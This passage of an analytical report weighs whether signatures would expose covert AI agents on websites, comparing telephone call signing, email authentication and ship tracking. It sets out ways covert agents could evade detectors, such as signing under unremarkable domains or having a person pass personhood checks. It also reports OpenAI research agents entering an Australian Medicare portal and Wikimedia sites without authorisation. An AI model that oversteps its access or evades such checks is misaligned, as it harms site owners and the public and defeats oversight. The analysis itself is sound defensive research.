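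The rate at which a classifier wrongly flags people has to be very low, because where people greatly outnumber unsigned agents, even a small error rate could flag more people than agents. The laboratory tests are too small to show that it is. In FP-Agent, the classifier that used both kinds of evidence made no mistakes on about 109 human sessions, a fifth of the total. But a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of people would have about a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes in 109 independent sessions (0.99¹⁰⁹ ≈ 0.33). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 sessions without an error, preferably each from a different person.

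Those people would also have to be more varied than a group of students. Someone who pastes an address, lets a password manager fill in a form or moves around the page with a keyboard may look more like an agent than the students did.

None of the academic studies measured these rates on a working website with real customers. DataDome counted 52.7 billion requests from AI agents and crawlers in a year, but its summary of the report doesn't include how many of them may have come from people or how many agents DataDome missed. Large security companies have enough traffic for such a study. Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs, runs nearly 3 billion times a day, according to *Introducing Precursor* by Elmore and Wolters. It is harder to find out whether a person or an agent made each visit. A company could use signed requests to estimate how many agents it misses, but it would also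 need a large group of visitors it knew by some other means to be people.

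## Three older systems of declaration: telephone calls, email and ships

Web Bot Auth is too new to show what happens after honest operators have been pressed to sign for years. Telephone calls, email and ships have had systems of declared identity for much longer, and there are figures on who declares and what happens to those who don't.

### How American carriers sign telephone calls

A caller can attach a false number to a call, much as a program can send another program's User-Agent string. This is called *spoofing*. American telephone companies (carriers) counter it with a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN. The carrier signs, not the caller. Suppose Nadia's bank phones her:

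1. The bank's carrier writes a short statement that contains the bank's number and a letter from A to C. It signs the statement and sends it along with the call, with the address of the matching public key.
2. Any carriers in between pass the statement on.
3. Nadia's carrier fetches the key and checks the signature. It can use the result when it decides whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

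The letter, or *attestation level*, shows how much the signing carrier claims to know:

| Level | What the carrier claims |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number |
| B (partial) | It knows its customer but hasn't verified the right to the number |
| C (gateway) | It can claim neither, for example because the call came in from abroad |

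All three produce a valid signature, so a verified call at level C could still have a false number.

To take part, a carrier needs a token from the system's administrator and then a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities, so publishing a key is not enough. More than 1,900 carriers take part, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that sets the rules. Since September 2025, a carrier that pays another company to do the signing must still choose the level itself and use its own certificate, according to GAO's *Federal Communications Commission*. This avoids the problem of one signature covering many customers, as Browserbase's does.

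### Legal deadlines and the share of calls that arrive signed

Congress made the system compulsory through the TRACED Act of 2019, which called for its "speedy implementation" (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, set the main deadline at 30 June 2021 and initially gave small carriers two more years. After finding evidence that some small carriers were the source of a large and growing number of illegal robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded message), the FCC brought the deadline forward to June 2022 for those without their own network facilities.

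Five years after the main deadline, 54.8 percent of calls received by the hundreds of carriers that use TransNexus' software arrived with a signature, according to the company's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The figure doesn't cover all American calls. It is the highest share TransNexus has recorded, although the share fell from 49 percent in October 2024 to 38 percent in September 2025.

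Use of call signatures is also uneven. TNS (2026), which sells call-protection services, found that 85 percent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5 percent of traffic between smaller ones.

One reason is that the signature can travel only over networks that use the internet protocol, so a call that crosses an older exchange loses it. Nadia's carrier may then receive an unsigned call even though the bank's carrier signed it correctly. Some carriers may choose such routes on purpose. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, cites industry groups that accuse scammers of routing calls through old exchanges to remove the signature.

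### Robocalls with valid signatures

TransNexus also publishes the share of robocalls at each level, which makes it possible to estimate how many robocalls have a signature. For every 10,000 calls in August 2026, its percentages give roughly these numbers:

| Calls | Number | Robocalls | Share that are robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | 3,380 | 54 | 1.6% |
| Level B | 570 | 22 | 3.8% |
| Level C | 800 | 62 | 7.8% |
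| Signed, but missing from the figures by level | 730 | Not given | Not given |
| Unsigned | 4,520 | Not given | Not given |
| All calls | 10,000 | 320 | 3.2% |

The first three rows contain 138 of the 320 robocalls, or 43 percent. If the 730 other signed calls included robocalls at the same average rate, about 50 percent of robocalls would have been signed. So close to half of all robocalls arrived with a valid signature, not far below the 54.8 percent for all calls.

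That leaves between 161 and 182 robocalls among the 4,520 unsigned calls, or about 4 percent. The rate among all calls is 3.2 percent, so a missing signature is hardly worth acting on. Calls signed at level C are about twice as likely to be robocalls as unsigned calls.

Level A should be the hardest for a scammer to get, but many bad calls have it. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, claims in a letter quoted by the FCC that 48 percent of illegal calls are signed at level A. In TransNexus's figures, level A accounts for about 17 percent of robocalls, but these are a different set of calls. Live scam calls aren't robocalls, and some robocalls are legal, such as a school's recorded message about a snow day. The American Bankers Association looked at 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had level A or B.

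In the best-known case, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that it could use the number.

Carriers have little reason to be strict, because they earn money from the calls they carry. The technical standard also largely lets each carrier decide what counts as a right to a number. Resale makes callers harder to check, because the carrier that signs may know only the reseller and not the person calling. Carriers also rarely lose the right to sign. According to the FCC, the industry body has never permanently revoked a carrier's token on its own initiative except for unpaid fees or missing revenue data, although it has revoked tokens after FCC enforcement.

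### How a signature helps to trace a call

Bad actors do obtain signatures, but the signature on a scam call still identifies the carrier that signed it. This helps the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces suspicious calls to their source. It starts with the carrier that delivered the call and asks each carrier in turn which one passed it on, until it reaches the source. In 2024 this took an average of 4.9 steps. Rupy (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, told a congressional committee that signatures help investigators identify the source sooner.

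The Industry Traceback Group (2025) found the signing carrier somewhere in the call's path in 70 percent of its 2024 traces. In 69 percent of completed traces, the caller received a warning or lost service. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the carrier where the call started had signed it in 65 percent of 2025 traces. The FCC takes this to suggest that the other 35 percent were unsigned, but that figure is probably too high, because in about 1,000 traces a carrier further along the path had signed the call at level A or B.

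Enforcement sometimes works quickly. Rupy cites a campaign that made more than 5 billion calls about car warranties in three months of 2021. After the FCC told carriers to act against it, the calls fell by 80 percent within 24 hours. On 2 September 2026, the FCC (2026) removed 14 carriers from its database, and every other American carrier had two days to start blocking their calls. The FCC penalised the 14 carriers for failing to correct their filings about how they prevent robocalls, a failure that is much easier to prove than a scam.

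But an average of 30 or more previously unseen carriers appeared in the 2025 traces every month. Other callers have switched to methods where a signature matters less. Rupy describes criminals who break into the phone systems of real businesses, and others who use *SIM boxes*, devices that place calls through many ordinary mobile SIM cards. Calls from a SIM box bypass STIR/SHAKEN checks and look like calls from ordinary mobile phones. The traceback group understands that this costs the callers more, which may mean the older methods no longer work as well for them.

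### The FCC's proposal to block unsigned calls

In May 2026, the FCC proposed a rule that comes close to the argument from a missing signature. It would require carriers to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over Internet Protocol, because the FCC considers such calls "presumptively unlawful".

The FCC can presume this only because the law already requires carriers to sign calls. A carrier that passes on an unsigned call over a modern network has probably broken a rule, whoever is calling. Under the proposal, nobody has to recognise a suspicious caller first, because every call is supposed to be signed and a missing signature is easy to see. A website can't make the same presumption, because people's browsers don't sign their requests.

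The proposed rule would not apply to emergency calls, calls that arrive from an older network, or foreign calls at the point where they enter the country. The exception for older networks is the most troublesome, and the FCC asks whether dishonest carriers would respond by moving entirely to old equipment. It therefore proposes two more rules. One would prohibit choosing an old route when a modern one is available, and the other would require carriers in the middle of the path to sign calls from older networks. Those signatures would be at level C, so they would show where the call joined the modern network but not who made it.

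### How a domain vouches for its email

Email began with the same weakness as the telephone, since the sender can write any address in the "From" line. Three checks now deal with it, and all of them use records that a domain's owner publishes in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names:

- *SPF* (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiver compares the list with the IP address that the message came from.
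- *DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a signature on the message. The receiver checks it with a public key from the domain's records.
- *DMARC* (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires that at least one of the other two checks succeed for the domain the reader sees in the "From" line. It also lets the owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

DMARC is necessary because the first two checks can succeed for the wrong domain. Suppose Mallory uses her own server to send Nadia a message with bank.example in the "From" line. She gives mallory.example as the return address and signs with the key for mallory.example. SPF and DKIM both succeed because the message came from Mallory's domain, but DMARC fails because that domain doesn't match the one in the "From" line.

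Mallory can get around this by registering bank-help.example and publishing all three records for it. Her next message passes every check, and Nadia has to notice that the address isn't her bank's.

Legitimate mail sometimes fails these checks too. When a university forwards a graduate's messages to her new account, they arrive from the university's server, which isn't on the original sender's SPF list. A mailing list that adds a line at the bottom of each message can break the DKIM signature.

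### What Google and Yahoo required

All three checks had existed for more than a decade by 2024, but many senders hadn't set them up properly. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail. The number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75 percent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, they apply to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record, although the record may specify no action against messages that fail the DMARC check. They must also make it easy to unsubscribe and avoid sending unwanted mail.

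Google phased in the penalties. It first returned temporary errors for a small portion of non-compliant messages, so that senders could find and fix the problem. TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* quotes Google's plan to begin gradually rejecting non-compliant messages in April 2024. In November 2025 Google tightened enforcement again, using both temporary and permanent rejections.

Senders responded quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. Valimail sells email authentication, but it also cites Google's own figures that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 percent and that senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. If the two figures describe the same fall, unauthenticated messages dropped from about 408 billion a year to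 about 143 billion, which is still nearly 400 million a day.

A few large receivers can therefore make declaration close to compulsory without any law. A shop that sends a newsletter can't ask its customers to leave Gmail, and adding the records takes little effort, so almost any honest bulk sender will do it. Telephone carriers had a legal duty to sign calls and five years to do it, yet barely more than half of the calls in TransNexus's sample arrive signed. The comparison is a little unfair to the carriers, because calls may have to cross old exchanges that remove the signature, and email doesn't.

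### Spam that passes the checks

Google's results measure unauthenticated messages, not spam. Spammers can authenticate their messages too, by buying a domain and publishing the same records as an honest shop. This was already common before the new rules. In its 2023 phishing report, Cloudflare found that 89 percent of the unwanted messages it examined passed at least one of the three checks.

There is no comparable figure for the period after February 2024, but that share may well have risen, since spammers who wanted to reach Gmail had the same reason to authenticate as everyone else. The rules could still help in that case, because if a spammer sends a million messages from one domain, complaints about the first few thousand can count against the rest. Google also tells bulk senders to keep reported spam below 0.3 percent of their messages. A spammer can escape a bad record by buying another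 domain, although receivers tend to distrust a new domain that suddenly sends a lot of mail.

Gmail still has to filter messages by their content and the sender's past behaviour. Authentication makes this filtering more reliable because it identifies the domain responsible for a message.

### How ships broadcast their identity

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) began as a way to prevent collisions. A ship broadcasts its identity number, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds while it is moving. Other ships and coastal stations receive these messages, and satellites pick them up farther out to sea.

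International rules have required AIS on passenger ships and most large cargo ships since the end of 2004. National governments mostly set the rules for fishing vessels. The European Union requires AIS on those longer than 15 metres, while some countries require it on very few.

AIS messages are not signed. A crew can enter another ship's identity number or broadcast a false position, and receivers have no key to check the message with. The equipment costs little compared with running a ship, but broadcasting shows a fishing captain's competitors where the fish are.

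### Satellite radar and untracked fishing vessels

A receiver that listens only for AIS can't tell a silent ship from empty water. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, published in *Nature*, used a sensor that doesn't depend on the ship's cooperation. Radar satellites send out their own signal and record its reflection, so they can detect metal ships at night and through cloud. The study covered coastal waters around the world from 2017 to 2021 and worked roughly like this:

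1. Software searched the radar images for ships and estimated the length of each one.
2. For each image, the researchers used AIS messages from before and after to calculate where every broadcasting ship should have been at that moment.
3. They matched those positions and lengths to the ships in the image. Any ship left over wasn't publicly tracked.
4. A neural network estimated whether each ship was fishing, from its length and its surroundings, such as the depth of the water and the usual traffic there.

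Between 72 and 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessels. Because of these gaps, AIS data alone suggested similar amounts of fishing in Asian and European waters, but about seven in ten of the fishing vessels that the researchers found were in Asia and only one in ten was in Europe.

The fourth step is less certain than the others. An unmatched ship has no AIS record to confirm its type, so the label "fishing" is the network's estimate. Radar also misses many small boats. The satellites take few images of the open ocean and pass over any one place only once every several days.

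*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* (Seguin and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of comparison to protected waters. It found industrial fishing vessels in 47 percent of coastal protected areas, and about two-thirds of those vessels were missing from public tracking.

### Innocent reasons for a ship's silence

A vessel that is not publicly tracked may still be operating legally, and the authorities may know where it is. Many of these vessels have no duty to carry AIS. Some governments make their fishing fleets use a separate satellite system and keep the data private, so the coastguard might know exactly where a vessel is even though it doesn't appear on the public map. In crowded waters, so many ships broadcast at once that satellites miss some messages, especially from the weaker transmitters that small vessels use. International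 guidelines also let a captain switch AIS off if broadcasting would put the ship in danger, for example from pirates.

Deliberately switching off AIS seems much rarer. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch and colleagues, 2022) searched for gaps of 12 hours or more in the signals of vessels that normally broadcast, in places where satellites usually receive AIS well. It identified more than 55,000 suspected cases between 2017 and 2019, which hid up to 6 percent of these vessels' activity. Some captains were probably hiding illegal fishing, and others were hiding from pirates or competitors.

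The 6 percent is a share of activity, while the 72 to 76 percent is a share of vessels, so the two can't be compared directly. But they show that treating every silent vessel as a suspect would mislead investigators, who would have to pursue about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing fleet. A vessel that usually broadcasts and then stops near a protected area is a far better lead, and investigators can find it only because it declared itself before.

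Even a good lead is difficult to follow up. A radar image gives a ship's position and approximate length but not its name. The ship may have moved a long way before anyone looks at the image, and a patrol vessel or aircraft then has to find it. On the high seas, the country where the ship is registered usually has authority over it, and investigators may not know which country that is.

### The three systems compared

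In all three systems, a call, a message or a ship can be detected even if it does not declare itself. Carriers and mail servers need no extra equipment for this, because every call and message has to pass through them, but detecting a ship at sea takes a radar satellite.

| | Telephone calls | Email | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 54.8% of calls arrive signed in TransNexus's sample | High among bulk senders to Gmail, but no exact share | 24 to 28% of industrial fishing vessels; 70 to 79% of transport and energy vessels |
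| Independent detection | The receiving carrier sees every call | The receiving server sees every message | Satellite radar, with gaps in time and area |
| Cost of declaring | A certificate, fees and modern equipment | A few records for a domain | A transmitter, and the loss of secrecy about fishing grounds |
| Follow-up power | Strong: investigators can trace calls, and the FCC can have a carrier blocked | Strong against the message, weak against the person who sent it | Weak: someone has to find the ship and have authority over it |

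## Would unsigned agents stand out? The cases compared and the numbers worked

Four cases of undeclared agents are known in some detail, and none was discovered because a signature was missing. They are Perplexity's disguised requests, Perplexity's Comet Assistant, Meta's Muse, and research agents that OpenAI was training and testing internally, one of which got into an Australian government portal in June 2026.

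| Agent | Could the operator have signed? | What gave the agent away | What confirmed the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's disguised requests | Yes | Visits to test domains that Cloudflare had set up | Perplexity's answers about those domains |
| Comet's Assistant | Not easily, because it runs in the user's browser | Amazon already knew about the product | Perplexity's public launch |
| Muse | Yes, and Meta later signed some requests | A known launch date, cloud addresses and odd pointer movements | Meta's signatures |
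| OpenAI's research agents | Yes | OpenAI's review of its own records | OpenAI's notices to the organisations affected |

In every case, either someone already had a company in mind or the company came forward. A covert agent with an unknown operator offers neither advantage, so a search for one would depend much more on the five premises. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Premise | Verdict | Main reason |
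|---|---|---|
| 1. Legitimate agents can sign | Supported for cloud agents, doubtful for agents on people's own machines | A company can guard a key on its servers, but not inside a program it gives to a million users |
| 2. Nearly all of them do | Unsupported | Meta was signing only about half of Muse's requests a month after it started |
| 3. Unsigned agents are still recognisable | Doubtful | Classifiers do very well on agents they have trained on, but their record on new ones is largely unknown |
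| 4. The flags are few enough to check | Unsupported | Nobody has published the necessary error rates from a working website |
| 5. A check can settle the case | Doubtful | Most checks need an operator who is willing to answer |

The second premise could still come true, since bulk email senders adopted authentication quickly once Gmail required it. So it's worth calculating how much stronger the argument would be if coverage rose.

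### One million sessions

Suppose a website receives one million sessions, where a session is one visit from the first page to the last. People make 700,000 of them and agents make 300,000, of which 10 are by covert agents. The website has a detector that flags 90 percent of unsigned agents, mistakenly flags 1 percent of people, and never flags signed agents. These numbers are invented, and in some ways they favor the argument that unsigned agents would stand out.

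At 50 percent coverage, about 150,000 sessions by legitimate agents are unsigned, and the detector flags 135,000 of them. It also flags 7,000 people and 9 of the 10 covert agents. A reviewer would have to check about 15,800 flags for each covert agent found.

| Coverage | People flagged by mistake | Flags on legitimate agents | Flags on people | Flags on covert agents | Flags per covert agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
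| 50% | 1% | 135,000 | 7,000 | 9 | 15,800 |
| 99% | 1% | 2,700 | 7,000 | 9 | 1,080 |
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 7,000 | 9 | 780 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 2,700 | 70 | 9 | 309 |
| 100% | 0.01% | 0 | 70 | 9 | 9 |

The last column comes from a short formula. Let *L* be the number of sessions by legitimate agents, *P* the number by people and *K* the number by covert agents. Coverage is *c*, the detector flags a share *d* of unsigned agents, and it flags a share *e* of people. The total number of flags is

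d × (1 − c) × L + e × P + d × K

and *d × K* of them are on covert agents. Dividing the first number by the second gives

flags per covert agent = 1 + (1 − c) × L/K + (e/d) × P/K

At 99 percent coverage and a 1 percent error rate, the total is 1 + 300 + 778, or 1,079. The 300 comes from honest agents that haven't signed, and the 778 comes from people.

Higher coverage reduces only the flags on honest agents. Once coverage passes about 97.4 percent, people account for more of the flags than unsigned legitimate agents do, and signing up the last few operators doesn't help much. The website then needs a detector that mistakes fewer people for agents. But a better detector barely helps at low coverage. At 50 percent coverage, cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent only reduces the flags per covert agent from about 15,800 to 15,000.

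This matters for agents on people's own machines. If a fifth of legitimate agent sessions come from software that has no safe way to sign, coverage can't rise above 80 percent. There would then be about 6,800 flags for each covert agent, or about 6,000 with the better detector.

The workload also depends on how long a check takes. At five minutes per flag, the 7,009 flags at full coverage would take 584 hours, which is a day's work for 73 people. With the lower error rate, one person could check the resulting 79 flags in a day.

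The most generous assumption is that the detector catches covert agents as easily as other unsigned agents, since a covert operator has a reason to test the agent against detectors first. If the detector caught only one of the ten, then even with full coverage and the lower error rate it would raise 71 flags to catch that one agent and would miss the other nine.

### Adding ordinary bots

The example so far leaves out scripted bots, which also don't sign. Suppose price checkers, password guessers and other fixed scripts add *B* = 100,000 sessions. If the detector mislabels a share *b* of them as agents, the formula gains another term, (b/d) × B/K.

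Two of the classifiers that Xu and Li tested mislabelled about 13 percent of bot visits as agents. At that rate, the scripts would add 13,000 flags. Even with full coverage and only 70 flags on people, the website would have about 1,450 flags for each covert agent instead of 9. If the detector mislabelled only one script in 1,000, there would be 20 flags for each covert agent.

A website might be happy to catch a password guesser this way. But it's a false positive for anyone looking for covert agents.

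### How much traffic is automated

Real traffic doesn't have the neat proportions of the example, and the companies that measure it disagree about even the basic split between people and machines:

| Network | Automated share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DataDome | 26.5% | Traffic to more than 75,000 customer sites, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | About 30% | Web traffic worldwide |
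| Thales, a security company | 53% | Traffic that its systems observed in 2025 |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | 57.4% | Requests for web pages |

The DataDome figure comes from Help Net Security, and the Thales figure from Business News This Week's *Are AI Bots Visiting Your Website More Than Humans*. FlowingData's *bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) quotes Cloudflare's older figure. The 57.4 percent comes from Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, while IBM's *The web’s top user?* reports 57.6 percent from the same live tracker.

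Much of the gap may come from what each company counts. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* explains that Cloudflare's headline number covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. For example, a person's browser might request a page's HTML plus 40 images, scripts and fonts, while a crawler requests only the HTML. The crawler would then make half of the HTML requests but only one of the 42 requests in total, or 2.4 percent. So Cloudflare's two figures don't show that the automated share nearly doubled in a year.

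The companies also protect different websites and use different detectors. A detector that mistakes an agent for a person counts it as human, so these percentages can't measure how many agents go unnoticed. *Bots outnumber humans online* (Ma and Wong, 2026) quotes Avani Wildani, Cloudflare's former head of AI research, who calls telling bot and human traffic apart "a constant struggle" for the industry.

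Most automated traffic doesn't come from agents. Help Net Security reports that DataDome counted nearly 25 billion requests from what it calls AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, but two Meta crawlers made almost half of them. Browsers controlled by an AI model, which are much closer to what this report means by agents, made 58.2 million requests in September, nearly five times as many as in August.

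DataDome analysed "trillions" of requests over the year to June, which means at least 170 billion a month. The AI-controlled browsers it recognised in September therefore still made fewer than one in 2,000 requests, compared with 30 percent of sessions in the example. A request isn't a session, and DataDome may have missed many agents, but 30 percent is clearly far too high for now.

Suppose instead that agents make one session in 1,000, and keep the 10 covert ones:

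| Coverage | Flags per covert agent, 1% of people flagged | Flags per covert agent, 0.01% of people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,160 | 62 |
| 100% | 1,111 | 12 |

With the ordinary detector, signing up every remaining honest agent would barely reduce the number of flagged sessions to check, because almost all of them belong to people. Coverage matters only once the error rate on people is very low or agents are much more common. The assumed ten covert sessions out of 1,000 is probably also far too high. If there were only one, every figure in the table would be about ten times higher.

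### When silence becomes bad news

There is a respectable economic argument that coverage might rise without any law. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why buyers should assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet about quality.

Suppose five people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Each has an inspection certificate that proves the car's value and can either show it or withhold it.

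1. Buyers offer $3,000, the average, for any car without a certificate. The owners of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars show theirs to get more.
2. Buyers realise that the best two cars are no longer among the silent ones, so they cut the offer to $2,000. The owner of the $3,000 car now shows her certificate.
3. The average of the last two cars is $1,500, so the owner of the $2,000 car shows his as well.

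Only the worst car is left, and buyers can infer its value from its owner's silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

The unraveling argument requires several conditions that hold for the cars but fail for agents. If they held for agents, the most reputable operators would sign first, so the remaining unsigned agents would look a little worse on average and websites would treat them more strictly. The next operators would then sign to escape that treatment, and eventually only those with something to hide would remain unsigned.

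First, an agent has to gain by declaring itself, just as a car seller has to gain by showing a certificate. An agent that declares itself may instead lose access, as Perplexity feared at Amazon, and then even a well-behaved agent has reason not to do so. Cloudflare has now made this loss more likely on many smaller websites. According to Melamorsicata's *Il web non è più per gli umani* (2026), since 15 September 2026 Cloudflare has blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements, for new domains and customers on its free plan. Owners can change the setting, but many people never change defaults.

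Second, buyers have to know that every seller has a certificate. A website can't assume this about its visitors, because people's browsers don't sign and some honest agents have no key. In the original example with full coverage, 10 of the 700,010 unsigned sessions are covert, so an unsigned session chosen at random has about a one in 70,000 chance of being covert. A missing signature is weak evidence of a covert agent when almost all unsigned visitors are ordinary customers. The website first has to pick out the likely agents, and for that it still needs the detector, which makes errors.

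Third, the certificate has to prove the quality that buyers care about. A signature doesn't prove that the operator is honest, just as car buyers would learn very little about a car from a certificate that gave only the owner's address.

Unravelling works better where a website can treat all visitors who don't sign badly without turning people away. If a shop reserves an interface for agents, no human customers use it, so the shop can refuse any visitor who doesn't sign. Gmail was in a similar position, because honest bulk senders could all authenticate their mail and lost nothing by doing so. On ordinary pages, which people also use, a website would have to reward agents for signing.

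South sees a cost even if this succeeds. Websites might give identified agents access and restrict anonymous ones, which would produce a two-tiered web.

### Covert agents that sign

The covert agents considered so far have all been unsigned. But a covert operator can buy a domain with an unremarkable name, publish a key and sign every request. The agent then counts as declared because its requests name an operator, even though that name doesn't help anyone find the real one.

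In the example with full coverage and the lower error rate, suppose five of the ten covert agents sign. The detector ignores those five. It flags 70 people and, on average, 4.5 of the other five agents, so there are about 17 flags for each covert agent it catches instead of 9. If all ten sign, all 70 flags are on people. Covert operators therefore have more reason to sign when the argument from a missing signature works better.

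A website could distrust unknown domains, but an operator can get around that by renting a remote browser from a company that already signs. A covert agent that only reads pages slowly and politely might meet all the conditions Lee sets out for Cloudflare's signed agents. Its purpose could still be harmful, such as collecting details about the staff of a company its operator plans to defraud.

Taylor (2026), in *Web Bot Auth: signed agents solve identity, not intent*, adds that someone might steal a legitimate agent's key, or that an agent might behave well for six months and then change because its operator's business has changed. Taylor works for Prosopo, which sells bot protection, and advises websites to keep watching how signed agents behave. This is good advice, but it means more checking, because websites would also flag some signed agents, which were left alone in the example.

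Signing carries a risk for the covert operator. If a website discovers what one visit was for, it can search its records for every other visit under the same domain. It can also ask the domain's registrar or the browser platform who the customer is, although they may not answer without a court order. An operator that uses a new domain for each job avoids most of this risk.

A covert agent may also not need public websites or shops. It could work entirely inside one company's network, reading documents and writing code, or run on a rented server that exchanges files only with its operator's other machines. Then no website receives a request and no bank sees a payment. *K* in the formula counts only the covert sessions that reach the website, so it is zero for this kind of agent, however many there are. A company might find such an agent in its own network logs, but signatures on web traffic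 wouldn't help.

### What a check could settle

Suppose the website has a manageable list of flags. It now needs to find out what each visitor was, and the same few checks have to work for three very different kinds of visitor:

| Check | Person | Honest unsigned agent | Covert agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a signature | Can't provide one | Provides one if it has a key | Leaves, or signs under a dull name |
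| Set a CAPTCHA | Usually passes | May pass | May pass |
| Ask the suspected operator | The operator has no record of the visit | The operator can confirm it | The operator denies it, or nobody knows whom to ask |
| Ask the card's issuer | The cardholder confirms the payment | The cardholder confirms the payment | The cardholder confirms the payment |
| Ask for proof of a person | Passes with the right device or credential | The user can pass for it | The operator can pass for it |

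The first check can clear an honest agent with very little work, which could by itself shorten the list, but it doesn't help distinguish a person from a covert agent.

A website can get a definite answer by asking the operator, but only if it asks the right company and that company keeps good records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, investigated whether OpenAI's agents had been active on its websites. Its *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reports test edits, unsuccessful attempts to misuse a note-taking tool and millions of automated requests. Wikipedia lets bots edit if they disclose themselves and the community approves them, but nobody had asked for approval.

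Even after that investigation, the foundation says only that the activity came from agents "we believe to be operated by OpenAI". It complains about the effort that attribution took, and asks AI companies to run systems that website owners can easily identify. The foundation is a large organisation with its own security staff, and it already knew which company to suspect. A small shop with an unexplained flag would have much less information to work with.

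The operator may also find its own records hard to search. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for incidents like these, using about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The search would be far smaller if a website asked about one visit at a known time, but thousands of websites might ask.

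The issuer's check shows whether the cardholder approved the payment, not whether an agent made it. Nadia would confirm the payment for her shoes either way. The bank could also ask whether she used an agent, but it would have to take her word for it, and a covert operator paying with its own card would deny using one.

Proof that a person is present is a more promising way to shorten the list. Taylor describes Private Access Tokens, which let a device show this without revealing who the person is. In the example with full coverage and a 1 percent error rate, if 95 percent of the 7,000 flagged people could present such a proof immediately, 350 would remain, leaving about 40 flags for each covert agent instead of 780.

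But that assumes no covert agent gets through. A covert agent's operator is often a person with a phone. If people present proofs for six of the nine flagged agents, the website clears those six and is left with 353 flags, of which three are covert agents. The proof shows that a person was available when the website asked, and the agent can carry on alone afterwards. The 350 people without a proof, perhaps because their devices are old, would face unnecessary further checks.

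None of these checks reliably separates a covert agent from a person who values privacy. They are better at ruling out honest visitors, so an investigator would often shorten the list of suspects without identifying anyone on it.

### Joining flags from different websites

A visitor that looks slightly odd on one website might look very odd when its visits to fifty are combined. If a detector wrongly flags a person 1 percent of the time and its errors are independent, someone who visits three websites has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly flagged on all of them. In practice the errors aren't independent. Someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability might trigger the same detector on every website, and each added flag would make the case against her look stronger.

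Few organisations could join records from different sites. A shop sees only its own visitors. Cloudflare sees far more, and Cloudflare (2025) reports that it handled an average of 81 million requests a second in 2025 for millions of websites and other online services. It used this wider view to search for Perplexity's disguised traffic. Visa and Mastercard can join payments from many shops, but they don't see what happens on the pages before the payment. A company that hosts agents can search only across its own customers.

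Whoever did this would need to recognise the same visitor on different websites, which is tracking. South warns that the traceability needed for audits can also produce sensitive profiles of people's behaviour across services. Such a system would be hard to confine to covert agents, because nobody knows which visitors those are until the flags have been joined. One safeguard would be to share only flags, delete them after a few days and require a court order before anyone can attach a name. This would make a slow investigation harder, but I expect most websites' customers would prefer it.

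The web has no body for tracing suspicious sessions that is as well established as the American telephone industry's traceback group.

### Would a signature have helped in the Medicare case?

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't plan to release. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. An agent running this model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

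OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government websites in unauthorised ways, and apologises for how the company responded. The agent was undeclared but not covert in the sense used here, because nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to hide it from the Australian government. OpenAI didn't know what the agent had done. This should be a favourable case for signatures, since OpenAI would presumably have been willing to sign.

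Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government released in November. Here they are in Australian time, with the likely effect of a signature on each step:

| Date | What happened | Would a signature have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | Only if the portal checked signatures and had a rule for this one |
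| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Perhaps, if the agency had noticed the signature and complained earlier |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | No |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | No |
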